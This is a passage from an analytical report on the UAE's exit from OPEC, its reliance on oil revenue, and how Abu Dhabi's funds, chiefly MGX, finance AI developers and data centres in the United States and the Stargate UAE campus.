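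ADNOC cannot earn all of this while shipping through the Strait of Hormuz is restricted. Its pipeline to Fujairah has a design capacity of about 1.5 million barrels a day, half of what the UAE produced under the quotas. For now, ADNOC may be unable to deliver the extra oil that leaving OPEC allows it to produce.

Officials and outside commentators explain the UAE's decision to quit OPEC in nearly opposite ways. The government pointed to rising energy demand over the medium to long term. The energy ministry also cited "accelerated investment in domestic energy production", according to Axios' *What's next for oil after the UAE's decision to quit OPEC* (2026). The energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, told EnterpriseAM that the UAE chose to leave during a shortage to limit the effect on prices and other members.

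Many commentators think the UAE is preparing for falling oil demand. Kingsmill Bond of the energy think tank Ember called the exit a rational move by a country preparing for a postwar world in which oil is in decline. In a column for ThePrint, Mihir Sharma argued that the UAE and Saudi Arabia both expect a post-oil world but have responded with different plans.

The economist Steve Hanke said in an interview with Fortune (2026) that the war had raised the UAE's discount rate, because Iran might prevent it from selling oil later. A higher rate gives the UAE a stronger reason to pump now, even if world demand doesn't fall. A $70 barrel sold twenty years from now is worth about $26 today at a discount rate of 5%, but only about $7 at 12%.

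The UAE's 120 billion barrels of reserves would last about 110 years at 3 million barrels a day and about 66 years at 5 million. A country that expects demand to shrink by the middle of the century should therefore sell faster. This means rising production is compatible with a plan to leave oil behind, but equally compatible with a plan to stay in oil for as long as possible.

ADNOC's spending plan is slight evidence that the company is not winding down its oil business. Its board approved $150 billion for 2026 to 2030, the same as it approved in 2022 for 2023 to 2027 and more than the $122 billion it approved in 2020. Inflation has reduced what the money buys, and the plan pays for more than oil wells. Still, a company that was winding down should at some point plan to spend less, and ADNOC has not. The board also welcomed an increase in reserves that would, at 5 million barrels a day, add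 about four years of production in the 2090s. That increase would matter little to a government that expected little demand for oil by then.

### Oil's share of the country's income

The best evidence for a move away from oil is in the national accounts. Non-oil activity made up 77.3% of the UAE's real gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). Oil and gas extraction made up the other 22.7%, a low share for a country with so much oil. The newspaper concluded that Abu Dhabi had built the "off-ramp from oil dependency" that other Gulf states had promised and rarely delivered.

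The non-oil economy is mostly trade, finance, construction, property, tourism and transport, much of it in Dubai, which has little oil. It grew for decades before UAE companies began selling AI. National statistics normally count refining and petrochemicals as manufacturing, so the 77.3% probably includes part of ADNOC's own business. The figure is evidence that the UAE is moving away from oil, but not that AI is replacing it.

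OPEC's quotas also helped keep oil's share of GDP small. If oil output rose from 3 million to 5 million barrels a day, gas output rose in proportion, and nothing else changed, the oil and gas sector's share of GDP would rise from 22.7% to about 33%. This is an upper estimate, since gas output need not rise as fast as oil. The rest of the economy would then have to grow by two-thirds to bring the share back to 22.7%, which would take more than ten years at 5% a year. By this measure, leaving OPEC could make the UAE more dependent on oil than it was in 2025.

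The government depends on oil more than the economy does, because it owns the oil and taxes other activities lightly. The UAE has no personal income tax, a 5% value added tax and a basic 9% tax on company profits. If the government kept 60% of the value of oil production and 10% of the value of everything else, then in a $100 billion economy with the 2025 shares it would collect $13.6 billion from oil and $7.7 billion from the rest. Oil would supply 64% of its revenue. These rates are invented, but no realistic pair would bring oil's share of revenue down to its share of GDP.

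Alexander treats this dependence as a basic fact about the Gulf monarchies, whose main income is "both volatile and finite". He reports that before the war, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast UAE budget surpluses of $158 billion over five years, but he notes that such forecasts depend largely on oil prices. According to EnterpriseAM, the UAE can balance its budget at a lower oil price than Saudi Arabia can, so it can withstand a fall in prices more easily, but it still depends on oil.

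GDP also leaves out much of the AI strategy. It counts production inside the country, so it doesn't rise when MGX's OpenAI shares gain value. Abu Dhabi could become much richer from AI without any change in the 77.3%. Measuring those gains would require the income of the sovereign wealth funds, and Alexander notes that none of the Gulf funds publishes the size of its individual investments.

### Spending oil income on AI

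The phrase "from oil to AI" is most accurate as a description of where the money goes. Bloomberg's *Middle East’s AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (2025) reported that ADNOC and Saudi Aramco had stepped up their work with national AI companies, using oil money to meet the companies' growing need for capital. Aramco bought a large minority stake in Humain, the Saudi counterpart of G42. In Abu Dhabi, most of the money moves less directly, from ADNOC to the government, then to the funds, and then to G42, MGX and their investments.

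The amounts are hard to compare, because some are plans and others are promises or forecasts.

| Item | Amount | Period | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNOC's capital spending | $150 billion | 2026–2030 | Plan approved by its board |
| UAE spending on AI | Over $147 billion | 2024 to late 2025 | The UAE's own total |
| UAE budget surpluses | $158 billion | Five years | IMF forecast from before the war |
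| UAE investment in the US | $1.4 trillion | Ten years | Commitment, not only for AI |

Excluding France, the UAE appears to have been spending about $45 billion a year on AI, from a total of about $89 billion, while ADNOC plans to spend $30 billion a year on its whole business. Counting the French data centre project at its full $58 billion ceiling raises the AI figure to about $74 billion a year, more than twice ADNOC's. But Alexander puts the French campus that MGX is building with Nvidia and others at about $10 billion, and treats the $58 billion as a reported plan for French data centres in general.

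Even that is more than the IMF's forecast surplus, which averages about $32 billion a year. The UAE must therefore be selling other investments, borrowing, using partners' money or counting sums it has only promised. The funds also receive dividends every year, as Alexander points out, and ADIA alone has an estimated $1.2 trillion in assets. Promises probably make up a good part of the total, since buyers of chips and data centres usually announce the whole price years before they finish paying it.

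The $1.4 trillion commitment is even harder to match with the money available, since paying for it would take 44 years of surpluses at the forecast rate. *Ambassador Al Otaiba on the UAE’s Diversified Future Post-OPEC*, an article from UAE Preferred, a site that promotes the country's business ties, reports that Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, cited the commitment as evidence that managing the oil supply with other producers is no longer the country's main interest. The commitment matters in diplomacy because it shows what the UAE wants Washington to believe about its priorities, but it is weak evidence of how much money will move.

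The UAE has changed what it buys more clearly than how much it spends. According to Phenomenal World (2026), the Gulf supplied credit and share capital to American technology companies for two decades, and it is now bringing parts of their infrastructure onto its own territory. Hosting infrastructure is a bigger break with the past than buying OpenAI shares, because sovereign wealth funds have long put oil money into foreign companies. ADIA's 2007 investment in Citigroup, for example, was not generally seen as a move from oil to banking.

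### Whether cheaper oil delays the change

ADNOC's agreement with OpenAI is an awkward example of a move away from oil. Its main purpose is to help ADNOC produce and sell oil more profitably, and if it works, the oil business may last longer.

AI can keep old wells producing for longer by lowering their running costs. Suppose a well costs $2,000 a day to run and each barrel earns $50. The company will shut it when output falls below 40 barrels a day. If AI cuts the running cost by a fifth, to $1,600, the well covers its costs down to 32 barrels a day. With output declining by 10% a year, that adds about two years of production. Most of Abu Dhabi's big fields are cheap to run and far from that point, so the main effect there would be more profit per barrel, or more barrels. A 1% increase on 3 million barrels a day is worth about $770 million a year at $70 a barrel.

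ADNOC's chief executive, Al Jaber, doesn't describe AI as a replacement for oil either. After the UAE left OPEC, he linked AI directly to energy production and said ADNOC was deploying thousands of agentic and robotic applications, according to The Circuit (2026). He has also presented AI as a new source of power demand. A week after the OpenAI signing, TradeArabia's *How the AI boom is changing the outlook for UAE energy stocks* (2026) gave investors the same message, describing rising electricity demand and advances in AI as opportunities for energy companies.

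Supporters of the strategy reply that oil income pays for the diversification, so when ADNOC earns more, Abu Dhabi has more to invest elsewhere. An AFP report carried by Digital Journal describes the hope that AI can help fill the gap when demand for oil falls. The chips have to be paid for before then. Semafor's opinion article *UAE exits OPEC to chase the future economy* argues that the UAE can put its oil income into new investments, while countries such as Iraq and Nigeria need theirs to fund the government.

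This reply is reasonable, provided the extra income goes into assets other than oil. Without that condition, any increase in oil production would count as progress away from oil, and no evidence could count against the strategy. Norway meets the condition with a public rule that requires the state to pay its net oil income into a fund, limit government withdrawals and publish the fund's holdings. Abu Dhabi has a similar kind of wealth but discloses much less of its accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a more profitable ADNOC leads to more investment in AI, more investment in oil or higher public salaries.

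A government whose oil company has just become more profitable can keep funding a disappointing AI project for years, whereas one with falling oil income needs its other investments to make money. Alexander's warning about unproductive projects therefore applies most strongly when oil prices are high.

### Income and jobs from AI

The federal AI strategy aims for AI to add about 14% to GDP, according to Khasanov. That is roughly three-fifths of the share that oil and gas had in early 2025. The comparison probably overstates how far AI would replace oil, because targets of this kind normally include the gains of every business that uses AI, such as a bank that processes loans faster. They would also include ADNOC's gains from using AI to pump more oil. The income of companies that sell AI or computing would be only part of the 14%.

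By a rough calculation, the Abu Dhabi campus would earn far less than oil does. Fortune puts the cost of the campus at around $30 billion. Alexander's figure of $10 billion to $20 billion or more per gigawatt would put five gigawatts at $50 billion to $100 billion. If the owners earned 15% a year, a good return, they would make $4.5 billion on the lowest of these costs and $15 billion on the highest. Selling 3 million barrels of oil a day at $70 brings in about $77 billion a year. The oil figure is revenue rather than a return, but Abu Dhabi's oil is cheap enough to produce that most of the revenue is profit.

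The UAE would not keep all of the campus's earnings, either. American companies will run much of the computing there, and whoever owns the chips and the models can charge far more than the owner of a building with a power supply. Alotaiba's condition about competing in invention is therefore very important to Xiao's idea of exporting intelligence, because a country that only hosts other companies' models is closer to exporting electricity and renting out land.

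Neither oil nor AI employs many people. G42 has more than 23,000 employees, and ADNOC has at least the 40,000 it gave ChatGPT to, in a country of about 11 million. A data centre needs thousands of workers during construction and far fewer afterwards. This would be a serious weakness in most governments' industrial strategies, but it matters less in the UAE, where migrants make up over 90% of the population, by Alexander's account, and many would have to leave if they lost their jobs. The state also does not tax wages, so well-paid foreign engineers contribute much less to its budget than oil does.

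Citizens' jobs are more exposed to AI than this suggests. Alexander notes that many Gulf nationals do clerical work in public administration, among the jobs AI is most likely to affect, and the UAE has announced that AI agents should run half of government operations. He expects retraining to be important and thinks the UAE could afford generous payments to citizens who lose their jobs. The money would come from its oil reserves and the funds it has already built up from oil revenue.

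## How Gulf state funds finance AI in the United States

Much of the Abu Dhabi oil money that goes into American AI companies passes through MGX. But MGX also invests money from outside investors, so some of the money in a large MGX purchase may not be oil income.

### How MGX raises money

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. On 1 July 2026, MGX announced that it had raised $49 billion for its first fund, $4 billion more than its target, from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026).

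Investors in the MGX fund include pension funds and other sovereign wealth funds from the region. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) describes raising money from outsiders as a reversal for an emirate that had long sent its own wealth abroad. MGX has not said how much of the $49 billion came from Abu Dhabi. If half did, the emirate's contribution would equal a little over six months of the UAE's AI spending, based on the UAE's own figures and excluding the French project.

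ADGM, the financial free zone where MGX has its office, registers the fund as a limited partnership established in May 2024. Investors in such a fund make a binding promise to contribute a sum, and the manager asks for the cash when it finds something to buy. The $49 billion is the total promised. The manager usually charges a yearly fee and keeps part of the profit, commonly 2% and 20%. On those terms, $20 billion from outsiders would bring MGX $400 million a year in fees, plus about $4 billion if the investments doubled in value. MGX's actual terms are private, but it has a way to profit from AI without using more oil money.

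### Shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

MGX has invested in three competing AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It first invested in OpenAI in 2024, according to Akin's *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX’s 2024 Year-End Board Meeting*. The sums below are for whole funding rounds because MGX rarely discloses its own share.

| Date | Company | Size of round | Valuation | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
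| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Investor |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | Investor |
| October 2025 | OpenAI (sale of existing shares) | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Buyer |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | – | Investor |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | Co-lead |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | Co-lead |
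| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | Investor |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (stock market listing) | Over $100 billion | $1.5 trillion | Buyer |

MGX co-led OpenAI's March funding round, but the published figures show that its part was modest. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. When the round closed at $122 billion, OpenAI (2026) named MGX as one of six co-leads and said that individuals had put in over $3 billion. If the three largest investors kept to their announced sums, less than $9 billion was left for MGX and more than twenty other institutions. MGX therefore bought at most about 1% of OpenAI in that round, and probably much less.

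MGX has made more from Anthropic. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX already held a stake when it co-led the February round, and that it bought more shares when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq. MGX put its unrealised gain at about $20 billion, based on the closing price on 19 November. At $70 a barrel, the UAE would have to sell 3 million barrels of oil a day for 95 days to take in that much.

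Much of the gain came from the rise in Anthropic's valuation. An investor who put $1 billion into the February round would have had shares worth about $3.4 billion at the listing price nine months later, after allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued in between. But the gain is unrealised, meaning MGX has not sold the shares, and a large shareholder usually can't sell quickly without pushing the price down. Some of the gain may belong to the fund's outside investors.

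MGX's investment in xAI became a stake in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, when the two companies merged. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June. At their October meeting, MGX's directors noted that SpaceX's revenue from leasing computing capacity was growing faster. They also reviewed investments in Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications with their own data, and Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs.

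Owning shares in rivals protects MGX if one of them falls behind. It offers little protection if customers spend less on AI overall, because all three developers would lose revenue. The portfolio also depends heavily on one country, since MGX plans to invest up to 80% of it in the United States, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Anchored in US AI Ecosystem*.

### American data centres

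In January 2025 MGX joined OpenAI, SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle as the first investors in Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States over four years. Stargate UAE is named after this project. OpenAI has since arranged much of the American construction through separate contracts with Oracle and others, so the $500 billion figure is a poor guide to how much MGX has paid.

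In September 2024 MGX, Microsoft and the American asset manager BlackRock formed a partnership to invest in data centres and the power stations that supply them, according to the encyclopedia entry *MGX Fund Management Limited*. They aimed to raise $30 billion from investors and, with borrowing, to spend up to $100 billion. A year later MGX, BlackRock's infrastructure business and the partnership agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. They have completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expand the company, Varghese reports. MGX's fund also owns part of the North American business of Vantage, another operator, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*.

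Data centres are usually a steadier investment than shares in AI developers, because tenants sign leases for many years. Borrowing makes the investment riskier. If buyers financed a $40 billion purchase in the proportions that MGX and its partners planned, they would put in $12 billion and borrow $28 billion. A 20% fall in the buildings' value would then cost them $8 billion, two-thirds of the money they put in.

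### The $1.4 trillion framework

In March 2025, after Sheikh Tahnoon met President Trump in Washington, the White House announced that the UAE had committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. The commitment averages $140 billion a year. If MGX invested $10 billion a year for the whole decade, all of it in the United States, it would supply about 7% of the total. The rest would have to come from ADIA, Mubadala, XRG and other Emirati investors, and from their partners and lenders.

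The framework is a political commitment that does not oblige any particular fund to buy a particular asset, and no American company can sue if the UAE invests less than it pledged. Officials have linked some specific projects to it. ADQ, an Abu Dhabi state holding company, and the American firm Energy Capital Partners planned to invest $25 billion, mostly in power for data centres. Emirates Global Aluminium planned a $4 billion smelter, with Oklahoma later chosen as the site.

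The White House announced another $200 billion of deals when Trump visited Abu Dhabi that May, but many of them were not investments in the United States. Etihad, Abu Dhabi's airline, was to buy $14.5 billion of American aircraft. Oil and gas projects worth $60 billion involved American companies working with ADNOC in the UAE.

The power plan, the smelter, and the purchase and expansion of Aligned total $74 billion, about 5% of the $1.4 trillion framework. Only the $40 billion Aligned purchase is complete, and MGX's partners and lenders paid part of that. The true total is higher, because MGX has also bought several billion dollars of shares and Emirati funds buy American property and companies without much publicity. But the public evidence shows contracts for only a small part of the framework and intentions for the rest.

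The total also depends on whether officials subtract sales of existing American assets. If ADIA sold $10 billion of American government bonds and put the money into a data centre in Texas, it could report $10 billion of new investment, although it would have no more money in the United States than before. ADIA and Mubadala already own many American assets, so the UAE could reach a large part of the $1.4 trillion by moving money among them, while sending much less new money to the United States.

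### Matching the spending on Stargate UAE

When G42 and OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, the UAE promised to match each dollar it invests in the project with another for AI infrastructure in the United States. For the Abu Dhabi campus as a whole, the US Commerce Department said the UAE had committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own.

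The two versions can lead to different results. At the top of Alexander's range, a one-gigawatt site costs about $20 billion. If Emirati companies paid $12 billion of that and foreign partners paid the rest, the UAE would owe $12 billion of investment in the United States. MGX could put the money into a company that borrowed another $28 billion and built two gigawatts of new data centres, which would easily satisfy both versions. Or it could buy $12 billion of existing data centres, which would match the dollars without adding any computing power in the United States.

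The UAE would own what it bought in the United States, so matching does not double the price of Stargate UAE. The cost is the better return the UAE might have earned elsewhere. If the American investment earned 7% a year and the best alternative earned 9%, the UAE would give up $240 million a year on $12 billion. It may give up nothing, since MGX already wants to put most of its money into the United States. Matching is a cheap concession in exchange for American chips, as long as American data centres remain a good investment.

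### OpenAI's search for money in late 2026

When Altman signed the Abu Dhabi agreements, OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, an effort it had begun in September. A lead investor usually negotiates the price of a funding round, but OpenAI had no lead and set the price itself, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). MGX was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion by a group of UAE funds. BlackRock, the University of California's endowment and two existing investors, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, had also held talks.

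Demand fell short, and OpenAI lowered both its target and its price. *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured as First Close Is Expected to Miss* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 31 October the company had secured $11 billion towards a $20 billion goal and expected UAE investors to anchor the round. Two days later, OpenAI signed the four agreements in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) still put the possible size of the round at $20 billion to $30 billion.

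Investors sent OpenAI $11 billion on 6 November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* reported that a group of UAE investors, including MGX, had promised billions of dollars and was likely to be the largest investor in the round. SoftBank and the American investment firm Coatue were each discussing investing hundreds of millions.

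The reported total was $11 billion both before and after the signing in Abu Dhabi. The agreements may still have helped, since the two sides were presumably negotiating them while OpenAI was asking for money. But there is no sign that the agreements persuaded other investors to join.

OpenAI had trouble raising the remaining $9 billion and gave investors more time, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest and that existing investors had faced "lots of arm twisting". Investors worried most about the price, then about OpenAI's ability to keep raising cash, according to *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026). Anthropic's listing didn't help, because although it raised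 more than $100 billion, it valued the company at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion investors had first expected.

Abu Dhabi became more important to OpenAI as other investors held back. If the UAE group provided $5 billion, it supplied almost half of the money OpenAI received on 6 November but got only about 0.4% of the company.

### The Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti funds

The other rich Gulf states also invest in American AI, but most have put less money into the leading developers than Abu Dhabi has. The fund sizes below are rough estimates.

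| Country | Main fund | Assets | Known investments in US AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund (PIF) | Over $900 billion | $3 billion in xAI, through Humain |
| Qatar | Qatar Investment Authority | Over $500 billion | xAI (2024), Anthropic (2025) |
| Kuwait | Kuwait Investment Authority | About $1 trillion | The data centre partnership with MGX and BlackRock |

Humain invested in the same xAI round as MGX and said this made it a "significant" minority shareholder (Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*). Its stake then became SpaceX shares. Qatar's fund had invested in xAI over a year earlier, in December 2024, alongside Oman's state fund and Kingdom Holding, the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal's company. BlackRock announced that Kuwait had joined the data centre partnership. By investing in infrastructure, Kuwait has avoided having to choose among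 AI developers.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar have also promised large investments in the United States. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion in 2025 and later raised this to almost $1 trillion. Qatar's fund said it would invest $500 billion over ten years, about the value of all its assets. The UAE's $1.4 trillion is similarly close to the combined assets of ADIA and Mubadala, which are about $1.6 trillion. None of these states is likely to move nearly all its assets to one country, so the promises probably include borrowed money, partners' money and future earnings.

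Gulf funds have made a large, concentrated bet on technology before. In 2017 PIF and Mubadala promised about $60 billion to SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which raised $93 billion in all. One of its best-known investments was WeWork, an office rental company that later went bankrupt. Financial analysts criticised the Gulf funds for preferring speculative start-ups to property and infrastructure, and Hancock thinks some of the criticism was justified. MGX has invested in AI developers and data centres, but the data centres now depend on the developers for much of their growth.

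### Investor, landlord and customer

Abu Dhabi has several roles in OpenAI's business. MGX owns shares in the company, Khazna is building the data centre it is to use, and ADNOC, Mubadala and the emirate's government are its customers. The shareholding gives Abu Dhabi an extra reason to finish the data centre on time, and the large customers nearby can use some of the centre's computing power from the start.

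Owning shares in OpenAI could also tempt Abu Dhabi to buy services it doesn't need in order to support the value of those shares. This would be a poor trade. OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times its annual revenue of about $50 billion. If investors valued new revenue at the same rate, a $100 million contract from ADNOC would add $2.5 billion to OpenAI's value. With 1% of the shares, MGX would gain $25 million on paper, while ADNOC would have paid $100 million in cash. Abu Dhabi would need to own 4% of OpenAI to break even on a useless contract.

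Abu Dhabi therefore has good reason to bargain hard over what it pays OpenAI. The negotiators may be less inclined to do so, because different organisations record the gains and the costs, and a successful investment in OpenAI brings more prestige than a discount on software. ADNOC has not published the price, so outsiders can't tell which motive prevailed.

The shared risk is a bigger problem. If OpenAI ran short of money, Abu Dhabi could lose rent, see its shares fall and have to find a new supplier for its oil company and government, all at once. A landlord with a struggling tenant can normally rely on income from its other investments.

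### The objection that the financing is circular

Critics call a deal "circular" when a supplier invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Nvidia, for example, invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI spent the whole sum on those chips, Nvidia would get its cash back and report $30 billion of sales, having in effect exchanged chips for OpenAI shares. The sales would be genuine, but they would reflect Nvidia's confidence in OpenAI more than demand from AI users. Amazon and Nvidia, which both also supply OpenAI with computing, provided $80 billion of the first $110 billion in OpenAI's last big funding round.

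Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against the energy company Enron, complained in 2025 that Nvidia was putting money into loss-making companies so they could order its chips. Other critics have compared such deals to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers billions of dollars to buy their products. Many of these customers failed after 2000, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and future orders.

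The objection applies only partly to Gulf money. Abu Dhabi earned it by selling oil to the rest of the world, so an investment from MGX brings new cash into the AI industry, while one from Nvidia may not. But some of that cash can return to Abu Dhabi. If MGX invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI or its partners paid Khazna $300 million in rent, Khazna would report higher revenue. MGX, which also owns part of Khazna, could then value that stake more highly. An outsider who saw both gains might conclude that two businesses were doing well, even though MGX's own investment had produced part of each gain.

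The main risk is that investors will lose patience before OpenAI earns enough from its customers. It has promised to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centres, according to Deutscher, or about 13 years of revenue at the current rate. Spread evenly over eight years, that would be $83 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue grew by 77% in the year to September, and at that rate it would pass $83 billion within another year. At 20% growth it would take about three years. In either case, OpenAI would need outside money for longer than that, because revenue also has to cover salaries and other costs.

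Chipmakers and cloud companies invest in AI developers that are also their customers, which makes growth look stronger in good years but can make a decline worse. If growth slowed and investors refused to cover the shortfall, OpenAI would have to delay or cancel some of its orders. Data centre owners would lose expected tenants, and those with large debts would be in trouble first. Lenders would charge more for new projects. Falling revenue at chipmakers and cloud companies could then lower their share prices, leaving them with less to invest in AI developers.

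Abu Dhabi could afford a large loss on its OpenAI shares. If MGX held 1% of the company and the valuation fell by half, it would lose about $6 billion, less than 0.5% of the combined assets of ADIA and Mubadala. A general fall in AI valuations would cost much more, because it would also affect the investments in Anthropic, SpaceX, American data centres and the campus in the UAE. The UAE would still be rich, but the greater damage would be to its plan to make AI a new source of income, because the investments meant to replace oil revenue would be losing money while still depending on that revenue for funding.

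Defenders of these deals say that customer demand is real. OpenAI had over 900 million weekly users in March, and its sales to businesses more than doubled in the year to September. Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, as carmakers do with car loans. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that, unlike Lucent, it did not rely on financing its customers. Investors that don't sell chips have also bought into AI companies, including pension funds, the asset manager T. Rowe Price and the buyers in Anthropic's listing.

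The growth in revenue makes it hard to argue that suppliers invented the demand, but customers may still not pay enough, or soon enough, to cover the promised spending. OpenAI's difficulty in raising a further $9 billion suggests that some investors doubt that customers will. That is far less than the $122 billion it raised in March, yet investors turned down the offer even after OpenAI cut the price.

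### What the funds gain besides returns

Investing gives Abu Dhabi regular contact with the companies it wants as tenants and suppliers. MGX's directors can compare several leading developers and see which kinds of AI business are growing. This should help them decide what to build at home. The investments also give American companies a reason to support the UAE in Washington, where officials decide who may buy advanced chips.

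Some of MGX's other investments seem to have had more political than technical value. In January 2026 it took a stake in the joint venture that allowed TikTok to keep operating in the United States, which Trump wanted. In 2025 it invested $2 billion in Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, and paid with a stablecoin issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer keeps the interest on the dollars it holds, so at 4% a year the payment could earn World Liberty $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stay in use. The New York Times called the announcement "a public and vivid illustration of the ethical conflicts" around the company.

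The shares themselves give MGX very little control. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of that company's board. Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX. Even a stake ten times as large would not let MGX decide which models these companies train, where they build data centres or which governments they serve. MGX has more control over Aligned because it and its partners bought the whole company.

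Investors can also gain influence over a company that hopes to raise more money from them. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for accepting Gulf investment if it was purely financial. But he warned that investors who might join future rounds would have some soft power, which could make their other requests harder to refuse. By that reasoning, the UAE has more influence over OpenAI than its small stake suggests, because OpenAI does not expect to list on the stock market until 2027 and may have to ask Abu Dhabi for money again before then.

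## The five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI will depend on Abu Dhabi for computing power as well as money if Stargate UAE opens on schedule. On 15 May 2025, President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled the five-gigawatt campus that will house it. G42 is to build the whole campus on ten square miles and run the data centres with American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

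Most of the campus has not been built yet. OpenAI's gigawatt is the only part with a named user, and the companies have promised the first 200 megawatts (MW) of it for 2026. According to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of AI data centres, a satellite image from November 2025 shows two partly built buildings of about 100 MW each and no clear sign of others.

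### Who builds, owns and uses each part

G42 pays for Stargate UAE's buildings, Khazna constructs them, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the data centre, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Nvidia supplies the computers, and Cisco supplies the network connections and security, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025).

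It is less clear who owns the chips. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns them and that OpenAI will use them. That would make G42's investment much larger and riskier than a landlord's, because the computers in an AI data centre usually cost more than the building and lose their value much faster. If Oracle bought the chips instead, G42 would risk less money and could earn it back over the decades that a building lasts.

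The Commerce Department said that only American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies may use the computing capacity of the whole campus. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) reports that G42 was to keep 20% of the advanced chips Washington agreed to let into the country, and American companies would get the rest. If the campus had the same split, G42 would use one gigawatt and American companies would have to fill the other four.

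Microsoft, which Patel and colleagues call G42's biggest customer, is the obvious candidate for some of that space. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks about the campus with Microsoft, Google and the chip designers AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). A month later Microsoft and G42 announced 200 MW of new capacity, which Khazna would begin to open before the end of 2026. The companies' press release, Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*, does not place this project on the campus, and Khazna is also building elsewhere in Abu Dhabi, in Dubai and in Ajman, a smaller emirate. The project is easy to confuse with OpenAI's first phase, which has the same size and opening date.

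Microsoft invested $7.3 billion in the UAE by the end of 2025 and plans to invest another $7.9 billion by 2029, for a total of $15.2 billion, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft, G42 announce 200-megawatt UAE data center expansion*. By late 2025 it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country. The A100 is less than a third as fast as its successor, the H100, so this was equivalent to about 7,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects the first phase of Stargate UAE to have the equivalent of 253,000 H100s.

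Together AI, a San Francisco company that rents computing to AI developers, might also become a customer, though it is still some way from signing a lease. Khan (2026) reports in *Mubadala ties up with US firm Together AI for UAE investment opportunities* that the company is opening an office in Abu Dhabi and looking with Mubadala for investments in the UAE's AI infrastructure.

The later phases may not be built on the campus. Since the war with Iran began, officials have considered spreading them over several sites, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the project's details under review.

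| Part | Builder | Operators or users | Owner of the chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | Khazna | OpenAI and Oracle | Probably G42 | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Other 800 MW of Stargate UAE | Khazna | OpenAI and Oracle | Unclear | Khazna's target is October 2028 |
| Other 4 GW of the campus | G42 | American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies | Unclear | Planning, perhaps on several sites |
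| Microsoft's 200 MW, location unstated | Khazna | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Due to start opening by the end of 2026 |

### The first 200 megawatts in December 2026

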